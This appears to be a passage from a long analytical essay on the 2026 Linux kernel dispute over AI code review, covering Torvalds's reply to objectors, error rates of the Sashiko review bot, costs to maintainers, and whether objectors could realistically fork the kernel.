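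One forum commenter thought "social warrior" was barely different from "SJW", short for "social justice warrior", an insult for people who campaign for progressive causes. Torvalds applied the phrase to a kind of project, not a person, but anyone who had just raised an ethical objection could hardly miss the implication. Another reader was astonished by the line about "fear of new tools", which seemed to attribute people's concern for sustainable technology to fear.

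A different critic quoted the "La La La, I can't hear you" line back at Torvalds. The critic divided the problems with AI into technical ones and everything else, including pollution, the concentration of power and junior developers who never learn to write code, and argued that Torvalds was refusing to hear about anything in the second group. The criticism is fair, since in the same message he promised to "very loudly ignore" people who argue against others' use of AI. Even Killian (2026), in *Linux Creator Linus Torvalds To Anti-AI Devs*, an approving article for the hardware site HotHardware, joked about the physics of ignoring someone loudly.

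"Or just walk away" is harsher coming from Torvalds than from an ordinary forum user, because he has the final say on what goes into the kernel. Many contributors need to get code into it to do their jobs, and some of them may have read the line as a warning, even though he wasn't expelling anybody.

Many of Torvalds's critics were ruder than he was, and one wanted to slap him. Their rudeness matters less, though, because they don't decide whether anyone's patches get merged.

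Torvalds was harsher still later in the thread, after Pinchart persisted with his objections. "If you don't have technical reasons, you don't have reasons," he wrote in a message quoted by a Slashdot commenter, and he told Pinchart to "keep your ethics where they belong - in your personal life". He was now ruling out ethical arguments entirely, whereas the word "primarily" in his 14 July post had left a little room for them.

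Torvalds's rule also doesn't describe how his own project works. Another Slashdot commenter pointed out that kernel developers had accepted changes that replaced words such as "blacklist" for nontechnical reasons. The kernel's style guide has advised against new uses of that word since 2020.

### "Clearly hasn't actually used it"

The remark about doubters is an argument as well as an insult. Written out, it runs:

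1. Everyone who has actually used AI knows that it is useful.
2. This person doubts that AI is useful.
3. So this person hasn't actually used it.

The conclusion follows, but the first step covers every user, so a single experienced doubter is enough to refute it.

Torvalds is nearly right if "useful" means good for at least some jobs, since few programmers who have tried recent models would deny that. He is wrong if it means worth the trouble overall, because people with a lot of experience do doubt that.

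One doubter, a software maintainer, described on a forum what happened when somebody used AI agents to file 70 security findings against their project. One finding was real. Another was wrong, but while checking it the maintainer noticed a separate bug that the AI had missed. The other 68 were worthless. A second user then filed more than 60 findings, all duplicates, and a third sent another batch of duplicates the following week. The maintainer was glad of the two fixes but doubted that they were worth the trouble. Advising this person to try AI would be pointless, because they already accept that it has "demonstrable utility".

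A Slashdot commenter had worked at a company where AI tools reviewed changes that AI had written. Having watched people use the tools, the commenter doubted this whole way of working and worried that several human approvals might mean only that one popular model had approved its own code.

Miquel Raynal, who had asked for Sashiko on the flash memory list in July, wrote on 25 August that he was "partially satisfied" with it. He thought the tool well worth enabling and most of its findings correct, but some didn't justify another version of the patch, and the checking took him more time. Raynal clearly isn't the sort of doubter Torvalds had in mind, but Torvalds made no allowance in his sentence for maintainers who have used the tool and have reservations about the time it takes.

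It doesn't fit Torvalds particularly well either. In Mumbai in July, he said only that AI "hopefully" created more productivity than it took away. It's FOSS reports that he also said it could take hours to tell an invented bug report from a real one, because the invention isn't obvious until somebody investigates and finds no bug. Anyone who doubts AI's net benefit is therefore close to a position Torvalds himself took, and he has certainly used AI.

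People can also use a tool for weeks and be wrong about whether it helps them. In an early 2025 trial by the research group METR, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed AI tools, yet believed afterwards that AI had made them faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the result can't be used to judge how fast developers work with them now. But it does show that personal experience, whether an enthusiast's or a doubter's, is weak evidence about productivity.

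A forum commenter defended Torvalds by asking whether an LLM is more like a flashlight or a violin. A flashlight that doesn't work is probably broken, but when a violin sounds terrible, the player is probably at fault. The commenter had learned a lot from studying why AI agents failed, and some doubters surely did give up too early. But this defence changes the claim from "they haven't used it" to "they haven't used it well", so almost any bad experience can be blamed on a lack of skill.

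Someone objected that nobody can hone a skill with a hammer that strikes at random somewhere near the nail. The commenter replied that archers can't control the wind either, yet good ones hit the target far more often than beginners, and a programmer with an AI agent can always shoot twice. This argument works for programmers who write their own code with AI, but it doesn't help the maintainer who had to deal with 68 worthless reports from somebody else's failed attempts.

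A better defence is that Torvalds was exaggerating for effect in an email, and few people who know his style would take "anybody" literally. On this reading, he meant that most people who still call AI useless haven't tried the recent tools. That is plausible because the tools changed so quickly, and it fits his own history. In October 2024 he planned to ignore AI, but he changed his mind after using it and seeing what it found.

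This defence is weaker because the exaggeration reached more readers than the rest of the post. The extracts that Willison and Daring Fireball published both end with it, so they close on the claim that doubters don't know what they are talking about. They stop before "La La La" and "social warrior", which makes Torvalds seem more polite than he does in the full post.

Even if no doubter had ever used an LLM, the remark would rebut only the claim that AI is useless, which many objectors don't make. DeVault was willing to believe that Sashiko is good at its job. One forum critic compared AI to asbestos, an excellent insulator that people largely gave up because it causes cancer. Someone else liked the comparison but replied that the critic hadn't shown that AI's harms outweigh its benefits. That is the right question to argue about, and trying an LLM won't settle it.

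### A request for checking, and an answer about bans

The charge that Torvalds misread the request depends on what three people wrote in quick succession. Pinchart wrote that he expected "maintainers who want to act on sashiko reviews" to check them before bothering authors. He took for granted that some maintainers would use Sashiko, and he set a condition on how they did it.

Gushchin replied, "If the point to not use LLMs in general, let's discuss this", and said he didn't want people to make each use of LLMs more complicated instead. He called the SFC's recommendations "a very anti-LLM position in general". Torvalds answered "Yes" but added that this was not the kernel's position.

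The forum commenter who called that label absurd and a reason for concern thought it described Pinchart's sentence, when it actually described the SFC's document. Ferreira made the same mistake, but Killian got this right.

Gushchin was partly at fault, however. His "if" suggests that he suspected the request for checking was a polite way of keeping LLMs out. He had some reason to, because Pinchart did object to AI in general and argued later in the thread that nothing could ethically justify generative AI in free software. But someone who would prefer no AI at all can still make a sensible proposal for limiting its nuisance, and that proposal deserves an answer whatever the motive.

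In fairness to Torvalds, he was answering Gushchin's general question, which is the sort a top-level maintainer should settle. The projects he meant by "one of those anti-AI projects" also exist. Ferreira names Gentoo Linux, curl and the terminal program Ghostty among those that had limited or banned LLM-made contributions.

This reply largely clears Torvalds of misreading the request, but not of ignoring it. The only practical proposal before him was that maintainers check a bot's comments, yet he wrote about people who sing with their heads in the sand. Readers naturally took Pinchart for one of them. Torvalds would have prevented most of this with one more sentence saying that each mailing list could decide who checks the findings.

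The kernel project was never close to banning AI. By October, Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) had reported that developers had proposed dropping even the Assisted-by tag.

### How the headlines sharpened the quarrel

Most headline writers portrayed Torvalds as arguing with someone more extreme than Pinchart. Ars Technica described him in its headline as addressing "critics of AI coding" and in its subheading as ignoring "those arguing for a ban on AI tools". Participants in the thread were debating emails from a review bot.

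The article did discuss those emails, but it confused whose workload Pinchart wanted to reduce. In the passage that Slashdot reprinted, the issue is whether maintainers should have to face a flood of automated bug reports. Pinchart was trying to protect patch authors, and he wanted maintainers to do more of the work. A reader of that passage would take him for an overloaded maintainer complaining about the reports, and would see Torvalds's promise that the tools should help maintainers as a direct answer to him.

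TechSpot's headline, that Torvalds "tells AI critics to fork Linux or walk away", is much closer to his words. But he addressed the invitation to anyone who "has issues with" Linux not being an anti-AI project. He never asked AI critics who can live with the kernel's policy to leave. TechSpot didn't mention the request for checking, so its readers couldn't see the difference.

HotHardware went furthest with "Go Fork Yourself", a pun that turns Torvalds's brusque invitation into an obscenity he didn't use. Killian also wrote that some contributors wanted Linux to take an "assertive anti-AI stance", which is very different from what Pinchart had asked of maintainers. But he then described the post as not exactly pro-AI and noted that Torvalds had admitted the problems AI causes.

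Windows Central's article is also much milder than its headline. The headline leads with "social warrior" and says Torvalds is putting his foot down against "anti-AI comments", and a picture caption says there is apparently no room left for anti-AI sentiment in the kernel. People who read both articles to the end got the impression of a calmer Torvalds than people who only saw the headlines on a news feed.

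Tom's Hardware had the most accurate of the five headlines because it placed the "anti-AI stances" in the kernel's code review process. Ferreira also reported Pinchart's request correctly, apart from the mistake about the label. But "rebukes" implies that Torvalds was telling off someone in the thread for taking an anti-AI stance, and Pinchart's request for triage doesn't support that.

Several outlets picked up the story from one another. Windows Central credited the news site GamingOnLinux, and TechSpot's link to the kernel's mailing-list archive led to Phoronix instead. PC Gamer got the story from The Register, and its *It's not like natural intelligence is always all that great either* invited readers to fork their favourite "distro", a complete operating system built around the kernel. Torvalds had suggested forking the kernel itself, which is a very different job. Each retelling made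 it easier to lose track of the email from Pinchart that had started the argument.

A commenter on one forum called the headline there a "cherry pick" from an email with a very specific context. Others who had also read the email thought the headline was perfectly fair, and one wrote that the context changed nothing. They are right that the press didn't invent the harshness, since "fork it" and "walk away" are Torvalds's own words. But the context still matters, because without it readers could think Pinchart wanted to ban AI from Linux.

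## Does AI review help maintainers, and is it optional?

Pinchart's request for human checking is easiest to defend if Sashiko is often wrong and patch authors can't avoid its comments. Kernel developers had been arguing about both since March. Their estimates of how often Sashiko is wrong range from under a fifth to about half, and much of that spread comes from counting different things.

### How often the findings are right

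Sashiko found 53.6% of the known bugs in its developers' test. Gushchin wrote in his March launch message that the share had been in the low 30s a couple of months earlier. He doubted that it could ever reach 100%, because some bugs, such as performance problems and tricky build failures, are very hard to spot by reading code.

A tool could score well on this test by complaining about nearly everything, so the share of its complaints that are wrong also matters. On the Linux Foundation's code page for the project, *Sashiko*, the developers put false positives "well within 20% range" and say that most of them fall in a grey area. The evidence for this figure is much weaker than for the 53.6%, because it comes from "limited manual reviews" and the developers don't say how many comments they checked. Gushchin admitted in March that the project "desperately" needed better benchmarks, especially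 for false positives.

In *False positive identification rate*, LWN reader iabervon (2026) pointed out that Sashiko could score well at finding bugs and still make code worse, if it catches half the bugs in a patch but its other comments lead developers to add twice as many new ones. Nobody has shown that this happens on such a scale, and other people normally look at the revised patch. But the test by Sashiko's developers can't rule it out, because it used old changes whose authors never saw Sashiko's comments.

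Stoakes (2026), who had to deal with those comments, gave a harsher estimate. In *mm/huge_memory*, a March thread on the memory-management list, he estimated that about 50% were valid. He counted irrelevant comments as noise, including those unrelated to the patch. If Sashiko finds a real bug in nearby code, its developers may count that as a success, while the patch's author, who was fixing something else, may see it as a distraction. This probably explains part of the gap between his figure and theirs. He wasn't hostile to the tool, since he had already gone off to fix bugs it found in his own patches.

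Andrew Morton, the senior memory-management maintainer, got a much better number in the same thread by counting whole reviews. He searched for his own emails that mentioned Sashiko and looked at how authors had replied. In 22 cases the author said the patch needed changes, and in two that it didn't. One reply was unclear, a few said other code needed fixing instead, and 10 to 15 emails had no answer yet. Stoakes objected that 22 out of about 35 is only 63%, and that a review counted as a success if a single comment was right.

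Both men's accounts could be true of the same tool. If each comment has an even chance of being valid and a typical review contains three, seven reviews out of eight would include at least one valid comment (1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%), even though half of all comments would be useless. Morton's total may also slightly overstate the tool's usefulness, because some authors may have agreed to a change only to satisfy the person who decides whether to take their patch.

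Sashiko's developers could reduce the noise by having it report only its highest-confidence findings. David Hildenbrand, another memory-management maintainer, asked for that and called digging through its output "a pain". But Sashiko would then miss more bugs. Gushchin thought a hypothetical system that found every bug and was wrong 20% of the time would be "pretty attractive". Stoakes correctly replied that Sashiko was very far from that. It missed nearly half the bugs in its own developers' test.

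Greg Kroah-Hartman's figures instead cover the security flaws that people find in existing code with all sorts of AI tools. In March, after months of junk reports, he told Vaughan-Nichols that the AI-generated ones were now "good, and they're real", in a passage that Willison posted from *Linux Maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman Says AI Tools Now Useful, Finding Real Bugs* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). In August he wrote that LLMs are very good at finding suspected security issues, but that a third or more of their findings are "flat out wrong or harmful", even with the best tools.

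One forum commenter treated this as a rapid retreat from Torvalds's position and misquoted the figure as a third of *patches*. Kroah-Hartman was talking about what the tools produce, and people presumably discard some of the bad results before reporting bugs. Even without that filtering, the two statements are compatible, because a tool that is wrong a third of the time is much better than one that is nearly always wrong. Kroah-Hartman had not turned against AI, either. It's FOSS's *While Torvalds Makes Peace With AI in Linux* notes that he had used an AI-assisted fuzzing tool, which feeds software strange inputs until something breaks, to find real bugs in the kernel's file-sharing code.

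His figure of one third therefore doesn't disprove the developers' 20%. He gave no count either, and a security claim is probably harder to get right than an ordinary review comment, because the flaw has to be one that someone can trigger.

### What wrong findings cost, and who pays

The error rate matters less to maintainers than one might expect. Suppose Sashiko produces 100 findings, and each reader needs ten minutes to decide whether a finding is right. The table compares error rates of 20% and 33%. It leaves out the time needed to fix real bugs, which triage doesn't change.

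| Minutes spent checking | 20% wrong | 33% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Authors, without triage | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Maintainers, without triage | 0 | 0 |
| Authors, with triage | 800 | 670 |
| Maintainers, with triage | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Triage takes maintainers 1,000 minutes, about two working days, and saves authors 200 minutes at the lower error rate or 330 at the higher one. Maintainers therefore spend three to five minutes for each minute they save an author. There are also far fewer maintainers than authors. On these assumptions, Gushchin was right that a manual check would defeat the tool's purpose.

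The assumption that everyone works at the same speed is weak. An experienced maintainer might dismiss a wrong comment in two minutes, while a newcomer might need half an hour to work through the unfamiliar code. For 100 comments at the 20% error rate, maintainers would spend 200 minutes on triage and save newcomers 600. At that rate, triage saves time overall if patch authors take more than five times as long as maintainers to deal with a wrong comment. At the 33% rate, the threshold is about three times as long.

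Pinchart's rule therefore makes sense for patches from newcomers but is wasteful for patches from other maintainers. A mailing list could easily apply it only to newcomers' patches.

The zero in the table is also too generous, because if an author believes a wrong comment and sends a new version, a maintainer has to read it. Stoakes worried that a new engineer would repeatedly revise a patch to satisfy hallucinations until a reviewer told them to stop. But a maintainer who would read Sashiko's review anyway before accepting the patch loses very little by reading it earlier.

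### Correct reports that still waste time

A correct AI bug report can still be useless if someone else has already sent it. On 17 May Torvalds wrote that AI reports had made the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable", in a message that GamingOnLinux printed in full. Different people were finding the same bugs with the same tools. The developers on the list spent their time forwarding reports or explaining that the bug had been fixed a week or a month before. Because the list was private, the people sending reports couldn't see that others had already reported the same bugs.

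The remedy was new documentation that treats bugs found with AI as public knowledge, so that people report them openly. Torvalds also asked anyone who found a bug this way to write a patch and add some value of their own. These rules are sensible, and they address duplicate reports, which a false-positive rate doesn't measure. If a hundred people report the same real bug, none of the reports is a false positive, but 99 of them waste maintainers' time.

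His complaint about trivial fixes came a week later, when he announced a test release. In *Linux 7.1-rc5*, Torvalds (2026) wrote, "And yes, several of these series were triggered by AI code review." At that stage of a release, developers are supposed to look for regressions, things that used to work and have stopped working. A trivial fix to an old problem is unlikely to break anything, but he pointed out that there is still some risk.

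This complaint is more relevant to the July dispute than the one about the security list, because it is about AI review. The tools were finding real faults and the fixes were mostly harmless, but they arrived at the wrong time and someone had to handle them. Maintainers can solve this by holding minor fixes until the next release opens, as Torvalds told them to.

The volume of changes had grown throughout the spring. OSTechNix's *Linux kernel 7.1 rc2released* reports that Torvalds called this early test version "not small" and suspected AI tools were the reason, as he had with 7.0. By August he was calling large test releases a "new normal" and attributing the volume of fixes to AI review, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo*.

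In September Torvalds again blamed AI for an oversized Linux 7.3-rc2. The kernel already had a tag that could show whether AI was responsible, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, but nobody had used it to check.

DeVault counted only about 1,200 tagged changes in almost eleven months. A kernel release usually contains more than 10,000 changes, so the 20% increase that Torvalds reported in May for two releases means at least 4,000 extra changes across the two. Tagged changes alone can't account for that. Some contributors probably leave the tag out, and others may write a fix themselves after an AI has found the bug and see no reason to add the tag. AI may also account for less of the increase than Torvalds thinks.

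LLM-written patches can be a burden in a different way. Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, described a stranger who sent many machine-generated pages about memory management, then went silent when reviewers asked sharp questions. He thought that people who had written that much themselves would once have cared enough to defend it. Sashiko doesn't create this problem because it comments on patches that already have an author who wants them accepted.

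By November, AI seems to have become more helpful to maintainers. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) reports that Torvalds pointed to the many AI-assisted fixes in 7.4-rc2. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that BPF, a system for running small programs safely inside the kernel, had more AI-written fixes than bug reports. In May, Torvalds had asked for patches instead of bare reports. Someone still has to review the patches, but a good fix leaves a maintainer with much less work than a good report.

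### Torvalds's own use of AI

Willison recorded that in August, after the long hunt for the graphics driver bug, Torvalds let the AI write the explanation that goes with the fix. Torvalds suspected that the AI had been so ready to give up because the people who trained it were less stubborn than he is.

In October, Torvalds tried something more ambitious with AI. *Linus Torvalds Says He Likes Using AI* (Rudra, 2026) describes eight patches that reduce the extra work the kernel does when many threads read the same file, and that credit Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Линус Торвальдс тестирует использование искусственного интеллекта для создания изменений в ядре* ("Linus Torvalds tests the use of artificial intelligence to create changes in the kernel"; stuzer, 2026) reports that Claude Code produced the changes and their tests under Torvalds's direction. With eight threads, the kernel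 went from about 10 million small reads a second to more than 30 million. Torvalds kept the work in a separate branch, and it was unclear whether he would ever merge it.

That result on difficult code is impressive, and much better evidence that AI is useful than the audio program he vibe-coded in January. Yet that month, according to Slashdot, he said people need to be "very careful using AI when you're doing something real and important". When he asked an AI for a new interface for his guitar pedal project, the first attempt was "horrendous", so he pointed it to the version he had already written. He also repeated his complaint from Mumbai about superficial AI fixes.

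In each of these cases Torvalds picked the job and could stop whenever he liked. His experience shows what a skilled and willing user can get out of AI, but very little about contributors who receive an AI review they didn't ask for.

### Morton's proposal that authors must answer

Kernel developers came closest to making AI review compulsory in March, two days after Stoakes posted some patches to tidy up a memory-management function. Morton had been accepting sets of patches, only for Sashiko to list possible problems half a day later. He first suggested leaving the author 24 hours to look at the AI's review. On 21 March he said he would not apply patches "unless all Sashiko questions are resolved or convincingly refuted". He would also wait if Sashiko couldn't review the patches because it had failed to apply them to its copy of the code.

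"Andrew, for crying out loud," Stoakes replied. "Please don't do this." He had worked a 13-hour day to revise three sets of patches, and two of them did not apply in Sashiko even though they applied cleanly to Morton's tree. An author had no sensible way to meet that condition. He added that even if the error rate fell, an author could answer every question and get new ones with the next version, because an LLM often produces new comments when it is rerun.

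Morton argued that the first rule is not to add bugs. He thought that if half of Sashiko's comments were right, they were well worth the time spent checking them, and that merging less code would be worthwhile if it meant fewer bugs. This is a strong argument for reading the reviews but a weaker one for answering every comment, because an author can take the correct findings seriously without rebutting each wrong one.

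Pedro Falcato, another developer, objected that Morton's proposal would require contributors to "make the fscking AI happy", even though Morton did not formally require the human experts for each area to approve a patch. Falcato later apologised for his tone, but Stoakes's figures support his objection. Stoakes counted 1,358 memory-management changes from version 6.15 to the unfinished 7.0, leaving out one special case, and found 229, or about 17%, that none of the area maintainers had written or approved. Morton thought the amount of unreviewed code was very low, and the share had fallen a lot.

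Mike Rapoport, also a maintainer there, added that if slowing down for an AI was worthwhile, so was slowing down for a human, who can also judge whether code will be easy to maintain. Morton never gave a good answer, though he said he was still working out how to fit the tool in, which was reasonable less than a week after its launch.

Gushchin, whose tool it was, didn't support the strict rule either. He thought it was reasonable to ask authors to address critical and severe problems, but not everything an LLM raises. Stoakes suggested something similar, provided that each area's maintainers decide which of those comments are valid and that this doesn't take too long. He was already using Sashiko that way.

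LWN covered the dispute in *The role of LLMs in patch review* and thought it relevant to many other parts of the kernel. The thread produced no agreed rule. In April, a guideline was proposed for DAMON, the access monitor in memory management. *Docs/mm/damon/maintainer-profile* says that authors "are encouraged" to check the AI reviews and share their opinions, which is much milder than Morton's version. But Morton had already written that he now let patches "chill" until Sashiko had reviewed them, so the tool was affecting when code went in even without an agreed rule.

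### The ext4 trial

The ext4 filesystem developers introduced Sashiko more gradually. In April their maintainer, Ts'o (2026), announced in *ext4: fast commit* that it would soon email its reviews to each patch's author and to him. He planned to have it copy the whole mailing list only once the false positive rate had come down. He also told a contributor to feel free to ignore complaints about bugs that predated the patch, though he preferred that people fix them later or leave a note in the code.

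In May he put the question to the core developers at their weekly video meeting. According to Ts'o, they found the reviews quite good and agreed to have them sent to the list. His full message says they had some reservations, because Sashiko commented on older problems unrelated to the patch and sometimes on faults nobody cared about. One comment was that two processes could confuse the code that guesses which data a program will read next, but a wrong guess there does no harm. Sashiko's suggested fixes were also worse than its findings.

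Ts'o concluded that Sashiko was finding problems that people who knew the code very well had missed, and that it was better than most human reviewers. Another developer, Hillf Danton, asked whether Ts'o meant over 80% of the time or a couple of cases a week. Ts'o's message had given no figures, so the trial shows that experienced users were satisfied, but not how accurate the tool was. He had also asked only core developers, and occasional contributors might have been less pleased.

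A case from June shows what they valued. A patch to prevent a deadlock on damaged ext4 filesystems had reached its tenth version when someone who had been following Sashiko's reviews tested one of its warnings. In *ext4*, Zhou (2026), who wrote the patch, quotes this person as having triggered the crash that Sashiko had predicted would happen when the filesystem was unmounted. One case can't establish a false-positive rate, but reproducing the crash is strong evidence that this warning was correct.

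A human also had to reproduce it, which is roughly the check that Pinchart wanted. The ext4 developers had got the benefit without requiring that check before every email. They had also consulted the people who would read the emails most, while Morton announced his rule before doing so. That difference probably affected how each group received Sashiko more than any difference in its accuracy did.

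### "We're not forcing anybody to use it"

Torvalds's statement is true if "use" means running an LLM. No kernel rule requires developers to write code with one, and maintainers can still reject AI-written code. Less than three weeks after Torvalds's post, Kroah-Hartman, posting as gregkh (2026), announced he would reject LLM-generated patches to *staging*, the part of the kernel for drivers that still need work.

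Linux Pro Magazine's *The Linux Kernel Dev Staging Area Now Rejects AI-Generated Patches* explains that staging is full of easy jobs that teach newcomers how kernel development works, so having an LLM do them defeats its purpose. The ban exempts security fixes that the contributor has tested on the actual hardware. It shows that Torvalds's ruling left maintainers with real choices, and nobody treated the ban as an "anti-AI" revolt.

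Contributors have fewer choices than maintainers. They can't stop Sashiko from reviewing a patch they send to a list it covers, and the subsystem decides whether they get the review by email. DeVault wrote of "a growing expectation" that anyone who contributes will have to deal with such feedback. He cited no rule requiring this, but Morton had proposed one, and by August the networking maintainers wanted several models to review every patch.

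In fairness to Torvalds, a developer who has to fix a real bug that an AI found is not being forced to use AI in any way that matters. The bug would need fixing whoever found it, and attackers with the same tools won't ignore it. Kernel developers have long had to deal with compiler warnings and automatic test reports, whether or not they approve of the tools. Compulsion matters when developers have to spend time on incorrect AI comments, or when a patch is held up until it passes AI review.

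So "We're not forcing anybody to use it" is accurate about writing code but misleading about code review. Maintainers could make it accurate about both, with little downside, by letting authors ignore any Sashiko comment that no human has endorsed. Authors would still get reports of severe bugs immediately, and a maintainer would have to step in only when an author ignored a comment that looked important. Stoakes had suggested most of this in March, four months before Pinchart asked for a human check.

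## Can objectors fork Linux or leave, and did they?

Torvalds said people who objected to AI in the kernel could fork Linux or walk away. "Fork it" can refer to a legal right, a realistic option, or a way of ending an argument. GPLv2 gives objectors the legal right, but keeping a fork safe and useful for years would be very hard.

### What a fork would need

A fork of the whole kernel would start with about 41.6 million lines, including about 31.4 million lines of code. The rest are comments and blank lines. Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) gives those totals for the start of November. Nobody understands the whole kernel, so the fork would need people who know each subsystem it keeps. An expert on file systems can't necessarily tell whether a change to the networking code is safe.

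Those people would also have to keep up with Torvalds's kernel or do without its improvements. Corbet (2026) counted 14,251 changes from 2,362 developers in Linux 7.0, which came out in April. By October, Linux 7.3 had 18,765 changes from 3,021 developers (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever*). Over a release cycle of about nine weeks, that is roughly 300 changes a day.

Suppose an experienced developer could check 20 changes every working day, deciding whether the fork wants each one and whether it still fits. The fork would need 21 such developers working full time. If each cost $200,000 a year (another guess), the total would be about $4 million a year. A few rich sponsors could afford that, so money alone doesn't rule out a fork. But those 21 people would spend all their time sorting other people's changes, leaving none for writing drivers or fixing bugs, and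 they would be very unlikely to know every subsystem between them.

The flow of changes may slow down. Linux 7.4 began with more changes than 7.3, but Rudra (2026), in *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge*, reports that AI might not be the only cause. People expected 7.4 to be the next release with long-term support, which gives companies a reason to hurry their code into it. By mid-November, Torvalds was wondering whether the worst had passed (Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked*, 2026). Even at April's rate, a fork would still face about 225 changes a day.

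Security fixes also come out between releases. A post shared by Greg Kroah-Hartman noted that the 7.1 series had reached its thirteenth update when its support ended in early September. Users then had to move to 7.2. Anyone maintaining a fork that stayed on 7.1 would have had to find and adapt every later fix themselves.

Hardware support would probably be a fork's worst problem. Manufacturers write many of the kernel's drivers and send them to Torvalds because nearly every Linux system uses his version. They would have little reason to send them to a small fork as well, and even less to promise that none of their engineers had used an LLM.

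### Whether Linux's own rules make forking harder

DeVault calls the task "quite simply, intractable" and thinks Torvalds knows it. He says the project chose GPLv2 and two technical rules partly to make an independent fork as difficult as possible to maintain. One rule reserves some of the kernel's internal functions for modules (add-on code) with a GPL-compatible licence. The other allows the internal interface, the functions through which parts of the kernel call one another, to change in any release.

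DeVault is right about the difficulty, but two of his three examples don't support him. GPLv2 helps a fork by letting it take any fix Torvalds publishes without asking permission. The reserved functions don't hinder a fork either, because it has the same licence as the kernel. They mainly obstruct companies that want to keep their drivers closed.

The unstable interface does make a fork harder to maintain over time. At first, the fork's code is identical to Torvalds's, so every new fix applies cleanly. A year later, a security fix may call functions that the fork doesn't have, and somebody has to rewrite it. This happens more often as the two kernels diverge.

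The kernel's documentation gives other reasons for the policy. It lets developers fix a bad interface without keeping the old one forever. The documentation also advises driver authors to get their code into the main kernel, where whoever changes an interface also updates the code that uses it. The policy does discourage people from keeping code elsewhere, but DeVault quotes nobody who wanted it in order to stop forks.

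### Modified kernels that still depend on Torvalds's

Many modified kernels have lasted for years. Google maintains one for Android, and since 2008 volunteers have published Linux-libre, which removes firmware that comes without source code. Both projects regularly take new code from Torvalds's kernel and apply their own changes to it, so their survival may count less against DeVault than it seems to. Linux-libre needs only a handful of people because thousands of others maintain the code it doesn't change.

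An AI-free kernel couldn't work the same way. The Linux-libre volunteers can find blocks of firmware with a script, but no script can reliably tell whether a person or an LLM wrote a function. Disclosure doesn't help much, because few changes are tagged. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that only about 10% of the changes in 7.3 had an Assisted-by tag, while Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, guessed that about 90% of contributors now use LLMs. Removing a tagged change might also break later changes that depend on it.

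The Civil Infrastructure Platform, which LWN's *Leading items* (2025) covered as it approached its tenth year, comes closer to what objectors would need. It maintains a few old kernels for a decade or more, for industrial equipment that companies can't easily replace. So a well-funded group can refuse most new code for a very long time. But the platform still relies on the main project to find bugs and write most of the fixes, and developers of an AI-free fork would have to consider whether each fix was made with AI.

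DeVault goes too far when he says that outsiders couldn't maintain even a fraction of the kernel. A group that supported only two or three computer models could delete most of the drivers and ignore most of the security flaws. That would be a respectable project for hobbyists, but no use to a developer whose job is to make an employer's new camera work on the version of Linux that everybody uses.

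LLMs may also make forks easier for people willing to use them. LWN's report on the October meeting of senior kernel developers, quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), mentions concern that companies will use LLMs to maintain private kernels. A company can have an agent adapt hundreds of fixes to its old code, while people who want a kernel without AI would have to do that work by hand.

Even then, copying code doesn't create a community. Hansen (2026), in *Re: LLM based rewrites*, concluded that if somebody had an LLM rewrite the kernel and released the result under a more permissive licence, it would be a big fork with "effectively zero people to work on it".

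### "Fork it" as a way of ending an argument

People can fork a project whether its decisions are good or bad, so the right to fork Linux doesn't show that this decision was good. HotHardware's "Go Fork Yourself" captured how telling objectors to fork amounts to dismissing them when none of them can do it.

The invitation means more where a fork is realistic. In 2004, many developers of XFree86, the software that drew windows on most Linux desktops, objected to a new licence and moved to a fork called X.Org, which soon replaced the original. When a project could lose its developers like that, its leaders have a practical reason to listen to them. Kernel objectors have no such leverage, which is DeVault's best reason for saying they should be able to argue their case inside the project first.

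One forum commenter wanted several well-supported kernels, and thought "make a fork" wasn't a serious suggestion from a project whose foundation receives millions from technology companies. Someone replied that each of ten kernels would still be huge and need the same automated analysis. That is probably true, but objectors could choose any kernel maintained without it.

Torvalds's other suggestion, to walk away, was at least practical for volunteers, but people who work on the kernel for a living might have to find another job.

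### Departures and forks since July

No AI-free fork of the kernel seems to have started by early December, though the idea predates Torvalds's post. In 2025, while developers were debating draft AI rules, someone asked Lorenzo Stoakes whether it was time for a non-AI fork and suggested the name "Lorenzux".

No maintainer seems to have resigned outright over AI either. Stoakes came closest when he gave up several reviewer roles on 10 November, but he kept his main maintainer posts. According to Goodtech's *Noyau Linux* (2026), the reviewer roles covered the core of memory management, the code that reclaims memory and the related Rust code.

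TechPowerUp's *Long-Time Linux Kernel Maintainer Inundated With AI-Generated Submissions Steps Down* quotes him as saying that so many AI-generated patches were arriving that he lacked the "bandwidth" to review outside the areas he maintains. The headline makes this sound like a full resignation. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* describes his role more accurately and quotes his estimate that slop now made up about half of what he saw, "if not more".

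Stoakes was reducing his workload, not protesting against Torvalds's ethics or Sashiko, which he had used himself. But his decision is strong evidence that the tools were still causing some maintainers the pain Torvalds had said they should relieve. Goodtech reports that Mike Rapoport and David Hildenbrand, who also maintain parts of memory management, supported him.

In a thread started by ZILtoid1991, a commenter thought Giacomo Tesio's message of 16 July sounded like a goodbye, but did not report that he had left.

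The developer totals show no exodus. Work on Linux 7.3 began about a month after the post, and 807 of its 3,021 developers were new. The other 2,214 had contributed before, compared with 1,873 for Linux 7.0. A few dozen people could still have left over AI without it showing in these totals, since others would have taken their places. Nobody seems to have counted how many kernel contributors moved to other operating systems, so there is no evidence of such a movement, though a small one can't be ruled out.

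### The end of the Assisted-by tag

Kernel policy changed, but not in the direction objectors wanted. The change began before the post, when Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed on 1 July that contributors write only "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming the model gave AI companies free advertising. Stoakes was among the reviewers who approved the proposal. On 8 October, about 30 senior developers at the yearly Maintainers Summit in Prague agreed to drop the tag altogether.

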